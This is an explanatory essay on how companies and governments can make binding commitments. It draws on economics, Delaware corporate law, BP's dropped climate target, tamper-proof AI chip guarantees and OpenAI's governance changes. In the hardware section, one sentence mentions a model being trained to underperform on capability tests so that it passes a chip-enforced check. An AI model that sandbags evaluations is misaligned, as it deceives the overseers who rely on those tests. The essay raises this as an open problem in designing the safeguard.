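# Holding organisations to responsible conduct over time: irrevocable commitments and disincentives

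## What does it mean for an organisation to bind itself, and why would it want to?

Companies, governments and charities often promise to behave responsibly in future, for example by cutting pollution or holding back a product until it is safe. They usually keep the power to withdraw the promise. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use the word "commitment" (also "precommitment" or "self-binding") for the steps by which an organisation can give up that power or attach a penalty to using it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have provided new examples since 2023, as several have published safety pledges and some have later revised them.

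The oil company BP weakened and then abandoned a pledge to cut production. In 2020, under its chief executive Bernard Looney, it pledged to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. In 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Europe's energy crisis, it lowered the figure to 25%, as Euronews (2025) reported. BP dismissed Looney over his personal conduct, according to Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*. BP's shares fell nearly 18% in 2024 while those of its competitors rose sharply, and Elliott Management, a fund that buys into companies to press for changes, built up a 5% stake (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025 the new chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, announced that BP would raise spending on oil and gas by about 20%, to $10 billion a year, and cut investment in renewable energy by around 70%. Hart Energy gave the new target for 2030 as 2.3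 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, about level with or above the 2.36 million BP pumped in 2024.

BP could do all this because it was free to change its own target. By 2025 the executive who had set the target had left, a new shareholder was pressing BP to move away from it, and keeping the promise cost more than it had seemed to in 2020.

A commitment is a step by which an actor makes it impossible, or harmful to itself, to change course later. A bare promise hardly counts, although a promise made in public does put some reputation at stake. A credible commitment is one that others have good reason to expect the actor to keep. An irrevocable commitment is one that nobody, including the organisation's future leaders and owners, has the power to cancel. A commitment can be credible without being irrevocable, if cancelling it would plainly do the actor more harm than good. It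 can also be irrevocable on paper without being credible. Article 79 of the German Basic Law places certain constitutional articles beyond amendment, but Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, observes that Article 79 can itself be amended, and that the whole constitution lapses if enough people decide to ignore it.

### Removing an option and putting a price on it

The stock illustration is Homer's story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the song lasts. The rope takes away his option of going to the Sirens. By contrast, a smoker who deposits $1,000 with a friend, and loses it if she smokes again, can still smoke but has made it more expensive.

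Sánchez-Cuenca treats removing an option and penalising it as the only two ways to make a commitment credible. In a game theory table that lists the payoff from each choice, the first deletes a row and the second lowers the payoffs in it. Hernán Cortés removed an option when he sank his own ships in Mexico, so that neither he nor his men could withdraw. An overweight man who authorises his employer to dock his pay by 5% for every kilo he gains in a month has set a penalty, and his employer has a financial incentive to enforce it. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) adds some intermediate devices, such as making an option available only after a delay or keeping oneself ignorant that it exists.

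A disincentive is a penalty, arranged in advance, that falls on an organisation or its leaders if they break a promise but leaves them free to break it. One example is the "green pill", a contract under which a company must meet a climate target or make a fixed payment.

An organisation that has removed an option cannot use it even in an emergency, whereas one that has left a deposit can forfeit it and change course, for good reasons or bad ones. A deposit stops working once breaking the commitment is worth more than the sum at stake. Organisations can rarely remove an option physically, so they nearly always do it with a rule, which holds only as long as the people with the power to change it leave it alone. In 1985 the United States Congress passed a law that was to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987 and repealed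 the law in 1990, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca concludes from such cases that whatever makes a rule easy to adopt tends to make it easy to repeal, so the more credible a commitment would be, the less likely anyone is to succeed in making it.

### Why the best plan stops being the best

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that promises can fail even when leaders are neither weak nor dishonest. This can happen because of time inconsistency, which arises when the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best to follow when the time comes.

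One of their illustrations is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to live. In a version with invented figures, living there is worth $30 million to the households that would build, levees would cost taxpayers $50 million, and floods without levees would destroy $80 million of the households' property. The total gain to society is zero with no houses, −$20 million (30 − 50) with houses and levees, and −$50 million (30 − 80) with houses but no levees.

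The government would therefore like to announce that it will never build levees. Households that believed this would expect to lose 50 and would stay away. But if the houses go up anyway, the government has to choose between a total of −20 with levees and −50 without, and it builds them if it cares about the total. Households can work this out beforehand, so they build and collect their 30 at the taxpayers' expense. Society ends at −20 when it could have had zero, even though the government made the best available choice at every point and deceived nobody.

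Either kind of binding would solve this problem. If the government had no power to build levees, and could not restore that power, households would stay away. They would also stay away if the government had to forfeit more than $30 million to an outside party for building levees. Once the houses are built, levees are only $30 million better than flooding, so the larger forfeit would make refusing the better choice. Households would foresee this, and the government would never have to pay. With a forfeit of only $20 million, building the levees would still be better than refusing, at −40 against −50. Households would therefore build houses, the government would pay the forfeit, and society would be worse off than with no penalty.

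Kydland and Prescott put the general point in terms of two periods. Let S be the social objective, π₂ the policy chosen in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what the public does in each period. A policymaker who decides only when the second period arrives chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A policymaker planning in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

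∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The factor ∂x₁/∂π₂ is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, which they made in anticipation of it. In the flood plain example, people build houses there because they expect levees. By the second period those decisions have already been made, so the term drops out of the calculation. The two plans agree only if people's early decisions do not respond to later policy, or if those decisions do not affect the objective.

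In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the problem arises because no mechanism makes later policymakers take account of the expectations on which people have already acted. They are explicit that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the entire future. The argument requires only partial predictability, not perfect foresight by the public.

The same structure applies to a company that recruits staff and raises money by promising restraint. Once the staff have joined and the money is in the bank, the company already has the benefits of the promise, and keeping it is only a burden. BP's case had other causes too, since its leadership and its market both changed, but time inconsistency would have been a threat even without those changes.

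### Persons and organisations

A person who binds herself lives with the result, but an organisation's members change, so its rules often constrain people who didn't write them. Sánchez-Cuenca uses two imaginary laws to distinguish binding oneself from binding others. In the first, a devout government writes Sunday closing for shops into the constitution. It never wanted to open shops on Sundays, so the amendment constrains shopkeepers and later governments rather than the government that passed it. In the second, a government binds itself by adding a constitutional ban on subsidies to state-owned firms, because nobody believes its threats to let those firms fail. A founder who puts a safety rule into a company's charter, its founding legal document, may be doing both.

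Elster, a political theorist, made the Ulysses story the standard image of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and he was then inclined to see constitutions as a society's way of tying itself to the mast. The idea is much older. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza comparing Ulysses with kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. But by then Elster had come to doubt that constitutions were comparable to Ulysses binding himself. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits the change largely to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that nobody in politics tries to tie his own hands, only other people's. Elster found this too stark, though closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and he noted that even Ulysses constrained others by stopping his rowers' ears with wax. The part of a person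 that plans for the long term has some claim to govern the rest, but no group within a society has that standing, so a majority that entrenches a rule may be one faction tying up its rivals.

Elster's doubt about who is binding whom applies to companies almost as much as to societies. Another difficulty he raises, that a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its commitments, is less serious for companies, because they can sign contracts with outsiders and courts can enforce them.

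Binding also raises the question of which self should prevail, the one that makes the commitment or the one that later wants to break it. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy, because one of the two is under a spell. It is harder with BP, whose leaders were as clear-headed in 2020 as in 2025. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, offers a useful test. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repellent, but foresees that he will not always do so, has no reason to bind himself to avoid them, because he expects a real change in what is good for him. Binding makes sense for someone who expects his later judgement to be worse. An organisation that binds its successors is betting that, if they want to change course, poor judgement is a more likely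 reason than a real change in what is good for the organisation.

Verbeek also doubts that external constraints are always necessary. He argues that a plan gives the planner a reason to act on it and that only new information justifies reopening it, so a sensible person can walk past a bar simply because he decided earlier to go home. Some organisations may well keep promises in this way, out of habit and self-respect. But this offers little protection when the leadership changes, because the new leaders did not make the decision and will usually have new information.

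### What an organisation gains when others believe it

An organisation that binds itself gives up freedom, which is often a loss, but it can gain from what other people do once they believe its promise. In the basic case, one party must act first, by lending, investing or taking a job, and the other promises to reciprocate later. If the first party expects the other to break its promise, it does not act, and both lose out.

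Sánchez-Cuenca retells an example from North and Weingast's study of seventeenth-century England. A king with the power to raise funds arbitrarily has reason to restrain himself in peacetime, but he knows from experience that in a war he will take what he needs. His subjects know it too, so they are slow to invest or lend. If he gives up the power in peacetime, they can deal with him safely. A company that can make a believable promise of restraint stands to gain in a similar way. Investors who care about the company's purpose will put money in without demanding a veto over every decision, and skilled staff will join without fearing that they will have to work on something they object to. Customers can build their own business on the company's stated terms. A regulator may leave more to the company's discretion, which is hard to justify when it can't tell well-meaning executives from cynical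 ones by what they say.

If restraint puts a firm at a disadvantage and each firm fears that its rivals will cheat, all of them may cut corners even though all would prefer that nobody did. A believable promise by one firm removes one source of that fear, but its rivals are still tempted to exploit its restraint. The full benefit therefore comes only if they bind themselves too, or if each firm's promise is conditional on the others making theirs.

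Some of the gains from a commitment come at other people's expense. A negotiator who visibly cannot give way can give the other side an ultimatum and take a larger share. The timing of a commitment also matters. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, as reported by Sánchez-Cuenca, pointed out that Ulysses had himself tied up before he heard the singing, while governments usually commit under pressure and bind themselves to what they are being pressed to do. For example, if BP's leaders had made a binding promise in February 2025, they would probably have promised to produce oil.

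### When outsiders cannot judge compliance

The argument so far depends on outsiders being able to tell whether an organisation has kept its word. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, questions this for AI companies, whose work is complex and hard for others to evaluate. If nobody can say with confidence whether a company has "developed AI responsibly", then how to make that commitment credible may be the wrong question. Rosenstock also objects that the framing treats everyone as wanting the benefits of a promise without the burden of keeping it, and suggests looking for broader signs of trustworthiness, such as whether an organisation is competent, whether it recognises that others rely on it, and whether that reliance actually affects its decisions.

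The objection is sound for vague promises, because if nobody can apply a standard, penalties for breaching it will be either arbitrary or never imposed. But trustworthiness has a weakness as a replacement for commitment, as BP illustrates. It depends largely on the people currently in charge, and they leave. An outsider who correctly judged an organisation's leaders to be sincere would still know little about their successors.

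Rosenstock's analysis also suggests a partial remedy. Because intentions cannot be observed, it helps to have a signal that is hard to fake or expensive to send falsely. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it can run fast, because a slow gazelle could not leap that high. Bright colours are a less reliable signal, because harmless frogs can copy those of poisonous ones. A large deposit that an organisation loses if it breaks a promise is reliable in the way the gazelle's leap is, because it costs little to an organisation that expects to keep its word and a great deal to one that does not.

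This still requires a promise whose breach an outsider can recognise, such as "We will admit this auditor before each release and publish the report" rather than "We will be careful". Rosenstock also describes a drawback of such promises, which is that a company rewarded for passing a particular check has a reason to work towards the check and neglect what it was meant to measure.

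## Why can later leaders and owners undo almost any promise?

BP could drop its production target so easily because the target was only a policy statement. An organisation can make a firmer promise by putting it in a board resolution, its charter, a contract or the terms of its debt. It can even arrange to destroy something of its own if it breaks the promise. All of these are harder to undo than a press release, but someone always has the power to undo them. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated.

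### Statements and resolutions

Management can withdraw a policy statement whenever it likes. A board resolution is more formal, but the same board can reverse it by majority vote at its next meeting, and so can any later board.

Disclosing a target to investors does little to make it more binding, even though US securities law penalises companies that mislead them. *Green Pills* (Armour, Enriques and Wetzer, 2023), a law review article on corporate climate pledges, explains that companies have statutory protection against fraud claims if they attach suitable warnings to statements about the future. Without the warnings, an investor who sues must still prove that the officer who approved the statement knew it was false or misleading. A company that intended to meet its target when it announced it has not lied, even if it drops the target after a change of ownership. Shell published its target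 of net-zero emissions by 2050 with a disclaimer that its operating plans could not reflect the target, because 2050 lay outside its planning period.

Distant promises are weaker still. New York State sued ExxonMobil over what it had told investors about its planning for future carbon costs. In 2019 the court found no misstatement and added that no reasonable investor would base decisions on speculative assumptions about costs 20 or 30 years away.

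### The charter and the vote needed to change it

A charter clause has more legal force, since directors must obey the charter while it stands. But under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a company may amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired", including by changing its purposes. The board proposes the amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares approve it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, compares the charter to a constitution and says it is not a "forever" contract.

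Shareholders cannot propose an amendment themselves, so directors who believe in a promise can protect it by refusing to propose one. But shareholders elect the board, and a determined majority can replace directors who refuse.

A company can make its charter harder to amend by requiring a supermajority vote. Under Delaware law, only the same supermajority can repeal that requirement, so a simple majority can't remove it first and then amend the charter. If changing a safety clause takes 80% of the shares, anyone with slightly more than 20% can block the change. This helps if those shares belong to founders who care about the promise, but only until they sell, die or change their minds.

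A supermajority rule also gives no protection against a single buyer who acquires enough shares to meet the threshold, which a hostile bidder can do over the board's objections. A company may be able to escape the promise by selling its assets. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, the board and holders of a majority of the shares can sell everything the company owns to a buyer whose charter doesn't contain the promise. A careful drafter would extend the higher threshold to sales and mergers, but that makes it easier for a minority to block deals for its own gain. Until the late 1800s, most American states required every shareholder to consent to a merger. Small shareholders used this power to extract concessions, and legislatures moved first to supermajorities and then to simple majorities.

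### Public benefit status

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Several AI companies have chosen this form. It permits directors to give up some profit for the public purpose, but does much less to compel directors who don't want to.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. They satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

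Armour and colleagues describe how a company could break even a precise charter promise, such as net-zero emissions by a given year, without any director being liable. Managers begin with a strategy that fits the target, then miss some milestones and revise the strategy, until it is too late to meet the target. Each step looks like an honest business decision, and courts rarely second-guess those. A shareholder who sued on the company's behalf would also have to show that the company had lost money, even though abandoning the target had probably made it richer.

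Delaware companies can now give up public benefit status more easily than they once could. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares to become a public benefit corporation. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, reports that amendments signed on July 16, 2020 abolished the two-thirds vote for both entering and leaving the status. (Armour and colleagues give the abolished threshold as 90%, but the 2019 text has two-thirds.) An ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more. The change made the status more attractive to companies considering it, but also made their promises easier to withdraw.

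### Managers answer to shareholders, and shareholders change

Some companies try to secure a promise through their governance, by tying executives' bonuses to it, setting up a board committee to oversee it, or putting their plans to a regular shareholder vote. Armour and colleagues argue that all these devices make managers answerable to shareholders but do not bind the shareholders themselves.

A bonus for cutting emissions gives executives a reason to cut them, but shareholders vote on executive pay and can press for a different formula. Members of a sustainability committee may argue for keeping a pledge, perhaps to protect their own reputations. But they are a minority of a board that shareholders elect, and directors increasingly receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain when a broken pledge raises the share price. A "say on climate" vote openly leaves the matter to shareholders,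 who give an advisory opinion on the company's climate plan. Most statements of corporate purpose have no legal force.

This would matter less if the shareholders stayed the same, but shares in a listed company change hands every day, so majority support for a promise can disappear without any shareholder changing their mind. A new shareholder can also apply pressure without holding a majority, as Elliott Management did at BP.

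*Green Pills* gives a numerical example of how a change of shareholders can reverse a firm's best policy. A firm has spent $10 million on a renewable energy project and must decide whether to make a second investment. If it goes ahead, it ends up $15 million ahead if oil rises to $125 a barrel and $15 million behind if oil stays at $75. If it stops, it has lost the first $10 million either way. Going ahead is then the better bet if the chance of $125 oil is above one in six. (Armour and colleagues also count the forgone profit as a cost of stopping, which lowers the threshold to one in nine.) Shareholders who put the chance at 30% will want to continue, and those who put it at 10% will want to stop. If the first group sells to the second, the firm's best policy switches from continuing to stopping, although the project and the oil market are the same.

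Armour and colleagues think some companies would gain from making promises they could not undo, because investors who care about the climate would pay more for their shares. Kaja is more pessimistic, and uses a decision tree in *Corporate Purpose and Commitment Issues* to argue that companies rationally avoid committing themselves to a purpose unless the law compels them, apart from a few outliers with what the article calls a "self-destructive" purpose. The two positions differ mainly over how much investors will pay for a binding promise. If investors will pay very little, a company has no reason to look for a stronger way to bind itself.

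### Can one board tie the hands of the next?

In 1998 the directors of Quickturn Design Systems, a Californian maker of equipment for testing chip designs, tried to limit what their successors could do. The facts come from *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court decided the dispute between Quickturn and Mentor Graphics, which wanted to buy it.

Quickturn's patents had shut Mentor out of the American market for this equipment. In August 1998, after a slump in Asia had pulled down Quickturn's share price, Mentor offered to buy the company for $12.125 a share. That was about 50% above the price just before the offer but 20% below the February price. Mentor also set out to replace Quickturn's directors, who considered the offer too low.

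Quickturn already had a "poison pill", a standard takeover defence that lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder acquires more than a set stake. The new shares dilute the bidder's holding so badly that bidders normally wait until the board cancels the pill. A bidder can therefore try to get its own candidates elected to the board to cancel it. To prevent this, Quickturn's pill had a "dead hand" clause, which allowed only directors from before the takeover fight to cancel it. On August 21 the board replaced this with a milder "no hand" clause. For six months after an election that changed the board's majority, nobody could cancel the pill if doing so would help a bidder who had backed the new directors. A separate change to the by-laws delayed any special shareholders' meeting by about three months, so Mentor would have to wait at least nine months in all.

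The lower court upheld the by-law but struck down the no-hand clause as an excessive response to the threat. On December 31, 1998, the Supreme Court agreed that the clause was invalid, but on broader grounds. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company, and any limit on the board's authority must appear in the charter. Quickturn's charter contained none. For six months, the clause would have stopped newly elected directors from using their full powers on a question as important as the sale of the company. It might have forced them to breach their duty to shareholders by rejecting a good offer.

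A board that wants to make a lasting promise cannot limit the powers of future directors on its own. It must put the limit in the charter, which a later board and a majority of shareholders can amend.

In *Dead Hand and No Hand Pills*, Bainbridge (2003) argues that the court was wrong on both existing law and policy. Bainbridge points out that boards constantly make commitments that restrict their successors, such as bond terms that forbid a company to pledge its assets to other lenders and merger agreements that forbid it to look for a better offer. Bainbridge sees no clear line between these commitments and the no-hand pill, so a rule that invalidates the pill for lack of authority threatens all of them. In Bainbridge's view, the court should instead have asked whether the directors had acted properly in adopting the pill.

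The objection has force, because the court did not explain how much restriction is too much. A partial answer is that most ordinary commitments let the next board get out by paying. It can repay the bonds, or break the merger agreement and pay for doing so. Quickturn's new directors could not have cancelled the pill in Mentor's favour for six months, however much they paid. On this reading, which the court did not give, Delaware law allows disincentives more readily than the removal of options.

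Delaware has since given companies more room to bind themselves. In 2024 its Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company had given its founder rights over decisions that belonged to the board. The legislature responded the same year, and under the Delaware Code's *Powers*, a company may now agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent, despite section 141(a). An AI company could apparently sell a few shares to a safety charity and promise not to release certain models without the charity's approval.

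The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on January 20, 2026. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain the court's reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was open to challenge but not automatically void. The shareholder had sued nine years after the agreement was disclosed, which was too late. The court did not rule on whether the terms were proper, so a questionable restriction may survive if nobody challenges it in time.

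Neither change makes a promise irrevocable. A contract term that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable under the new law. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* notes that shareholders can still challenge what directors do under such an agreement as a breach of their duties. Jenkins, on the DealLawyers.com blog, expects that a board would struggle to defend in court a dead-hand or no-hand term it had agreed to in a governance agreement, but acknowledges that the other side has several arguments. The charity in the example could also release the company from its promise.

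### Contracts and debt

The people who signed any contract can agree to cancel it. This is harmless in ordinary business, where the promise protects the other party, who would have to agree. But a promise of responsible conduct mostly protects people who didn't sign the contract, so it can be cancelled without their consent.

Suppose an AI company promises a customer that it will not release a certain model. Releasing it would earn the company $500 million but do $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 100 million people, including the customer. Society would lose overall, but the customer would lose only $10. Courts normally base damages for breach of contract on the loss to the other party, so the company would owe $10. Armour and colleagues make the same point about emissions, where any one party to a contract bears a tiny fraction of the damage.

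The customer might ask the court to order the company to keep its promise. Courts can do this where money is an inadequate remedy, but they refuse when enforcing the order would require long supervision. To enforce a promise to develop AI safely over ten years, a judge would have to follow the company's technical decisions for a decade. A single, clearly defined act, such as publishing a report on a given date, would be easier to order. Even if the customer won a perfect order, the customer could sell its rights to the company. Any payment between $10 and $500 million would leave both of them better off and everyone else worse off.

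American courts also won't enforce agreed damages that exceed a reasonable estimate, made when the contract is signed, of the other party's loss. Lawyers can avoid this rule by drafting the payment as an alternative way of performing the contract instead of a punishment for breaching it. The company then has a disincentive to break its promise, but Armour and colleagues warn that a third party with no reputation to protect might still privately accept a fraction of the agreed payment and release the company from its commitment.

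Lenders are in a stronger position in one respect, because a loan agreement might let them demand repayment if the company drops its safety rules. Some existing loans have a similar term, known as a "proxy put", which lets lenders demand repayment if dissident shareholders replace most of the board. In the "dead hand" version, the old board cannot prevent this by approving the new directors. *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* (Griffith and Reisel, 2017) examines these terms in the context of a sharp rise in campaigns by activist hedge funds.

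A debt covenant like this can deter a takeover of the board when credit is scarce. But lenders have little reason to insist on safety rules that make repayment less likely, and they may waive the covenant for a fee. A company that can borrow elsewhere can also escape it by repaying the loan, so the covenant hardly constrains a company that investors are competing to fund.

### The guardian who can change its mind

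Suppose an AI company wants to promise that its models will never be better than second best, and that it will destroy itself if one of them takes the lead. Could it make this promise legally binding?

If a company wrote its promise into its charter, the board and shareholders could still amend the clause, and they would be most tempted to do so just when the company was about to pull ahead of its competitors. The company could instead place itself under a nonprofit parent whose job is to enforce the promise. But the nonprofit also has a board, which could decide that circumstances had changed and stop enforcing it.

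The founders might therefore set up a mechanism that automatically deletes the company's models or wrecks its computers, without anyone having to decide to do it. A Delaware company can in principle lawfully dissolve itself, but people have to start the procedure, and they can decline to. If the destruction were automatic, lenders whose loans depended on those assets would sue, as would shareholders objecting to the deliberate destruction of what they owned. A government that considered the company important to the economy or national security would probably intervene too. A large automatic payment to creditors would be easier to defend in court, but the company could renegotiate the debt before the payment fell due.

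A more promising scheme makes an outsider an owner from the start. The company issues shares amounting to 90% of its ownership to a prominent critic of the AI race. The shares carry no votes until the company takes the lead, when they become ordinary voting shares and the critic can shut the company down. A court would have less reason to object, since the critic has been an owner all along and nobody's property has to be destroyed. But if the company is worth $100 billion, closing it would wipe out the critic's $90 billion stake. The critic therefore has a strong motive to conclude that this company is the safe one to have in front, and could strike a deal with the board long before the shares convert. A critic who could be trusted to resist these incentives might well refuse the role.

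The condition that triggers the conversion also has to be unambiguous, and "taking the lead" is not. Companies rank differently on different tests and cannot inspect their rivals' unreleased models. A loosely worded condition might close a company by mistake. The obvious safeguard is to let somebody decide whether the condition has been met, but that gives discretion to another guardian.

Every promise needs an enforcer, but the enforcer can relent, and so can anyone appointed to oversee the enforcer. Adding enforcers may still help. If three people must all agree before the company can escape its promise, and each has a 30% chance of giving way, the chance that all three do is under 3%, provided that their decisions are independent. Their decisions probably would not be independent, because all three would be tempted by the same fortune and hear the same arguments about national security.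 The regress ends only if the last enforcer is something that cannot be persuaded, such as a machine.

### A lock built into the computing hardware

Developers train advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and a chip that blocked forbidden work could not be bribed or persuaded to allow it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They would seal each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" can read everything going in or out and block operations that break a set of rules. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also disable the chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses.

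A rule might cap the computation used to train any one model. Each guarantee processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and attach a signed receipt before passing the result to the next chip. The processors could add up the receipts from the beginning of training and stop training at the limit. They could also prove to outsiders that the model had stayed under the limit, without revealing how the company had built it.

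Petrie and colleagues' proposal for "binding commitments" uses the same mechanism. The owner of the chips chooses a set of rules and a period during which not even the owner can revoke them. The devices can prove to others that the commitment exists. Two rivals who distrust each other could each bind a few of their chips, check that the other had done the same, and continue in turns until most of their chips were under the rules. To avoid a gap when the period ends, each could also promise to renew some time in advance, so that the other would have warning if a renewal was missed.

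While the period lasts, this would bind a company more firmly than anything in company law, because neither a shareholder vote nor a new chief executive could lift the rules. However, a chip can enforce only rules it can check. A limit on computation qualifies, but "never better than second best" does not, because the chip has no information about rivals' models. A rule could require capability tests during training, but a developer might train a model to underperform on them, and Petrie and colleagues describe making the tests robust against this as a very difficult open problem. A chip also cannot detect whether someone searching for a software flaw intends to repair it or exploit it.

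The full system was still a proposal when Petrie and colleagues published it in April 2025. Chips with "confidential computing" features could already encrypt data and prove certain facts about their own configuration, and researchers had used these features to build a prototype for testing a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. But the versions then available for AI chips did not cover work spread over many chips, which large training runs require. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design was feasible, but they expected that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years, and that early versions might have to compromise on both.

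Even a finished version would expire, partly by design. Rules written today will contain mistakes, which nobody could correct if the rules were permanent. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that rulesets have fixed lifespans and that devices stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. If the owner alone controls the next ruleset, the commitment lasts only until the current one expires. If updates need signatures from outsiders, such as a group of governments, those outsiders become the guardians, and they too can change their minds.

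The rules also apply only to the chips, not to the company that owns them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones, so even enforced rules could not bind every participant permanently. A company could likewise buy or rent unrestricted chips for as long as they were available. Escaping the commitment would then take roughly the money and time needed to replace the locked chips.

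## Can a trust, a nonprofit parent or special shares hold a promise in place?

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a body outside the usual chain of shareholders and directors responsible for protecting their founding promise. At OpenAI this is a nonprofit parent, and at Anthropic it is a trust that holds a special share. Investors do not choose the members of either body, so in theory those members can refuse what investors want. Bodies like these have slowed some changes and brought them into public view, but most have given in under enough pressure from staff, investors or a new owner. The ones that have lasted for decades are at companies where keeping the promise requires little sacrifice from anyone.

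### OpenAI's nonprofit and its five-day revolt

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations were too small for its plans, and in 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. As *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes, the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors, so investors had no say in who ran it. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest.

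OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and if the stake grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also warned investors in writing that they might lose everything and would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On paper this was a very strong guardian. The directors apparently owned little or none of the subsidiary, and their only duty was to the mission. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed a fifth, chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. People still dispute their reasons. Fried and Reiter think worry about how fast Altman was bringing products to market played some part, but allow that the directors may simply have disliked him.

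Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, learned of Altman's removal only moments before it was announced. It pressed for his return and then announced that he and his colleagues would join Microsoft instead. On November 20 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. On November 22 the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and all the directors except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave.

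This happened without anyone amending a charter or winning a lawsuit. The directors kept all their legal powers throughout, but what they were guarding consisted largely of people who could move to Microsoft within days. If the directors had held firm, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the same researchers did the same work for an ordinary profit-making owner.

Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. This probably overstates the directors' effect, since some of those researchers might have left anyway. But the episode did replace most of the directors with people who were widely expected to behave differently.

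### What two attorneys general could and could not save

The limit on investors' returns stayed in place for another two years. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no such limit. The nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on removing the limit.

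OpenAI's parent is a charity incorporated in Delaware with large operations in California, so it needed the approval of both states' attorneys general to give up control of the company. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and in late October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead. Delaware set out its conditions in a "statement of no objection" and California in a memorandum of understanding.

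Under those conditions the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. It can also veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's stated public benefit. The company's charter says directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and can stop the release of a model that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

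This is much firmer than ordinary public benefit status, which lets directors strike almost any balance they like. Directors are also protected from liability for putting safety before profit. Investors gained only a weak power in return. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

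The financial promise fared much worse. The Foundation received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough, while Microsoft held 27% and other investors and staff held 47%. The early investor in the example above could now keep the whole $3 billion. The mission's wording also changed. In 2019 the mission was to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The 2025 charter drops "safe" from that phrase and lists safe development among the things the company "may also" support.

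The Foundation is also less separate from the company than the documents suggest. All but one of its directors, including Altman, were also to sit on the company's board, so if they overruled the company, they would mostly be overruling their own decisions. The attorneys general can step in if the directors neglect the mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt they will have the will, the means or the political strength to do it well.

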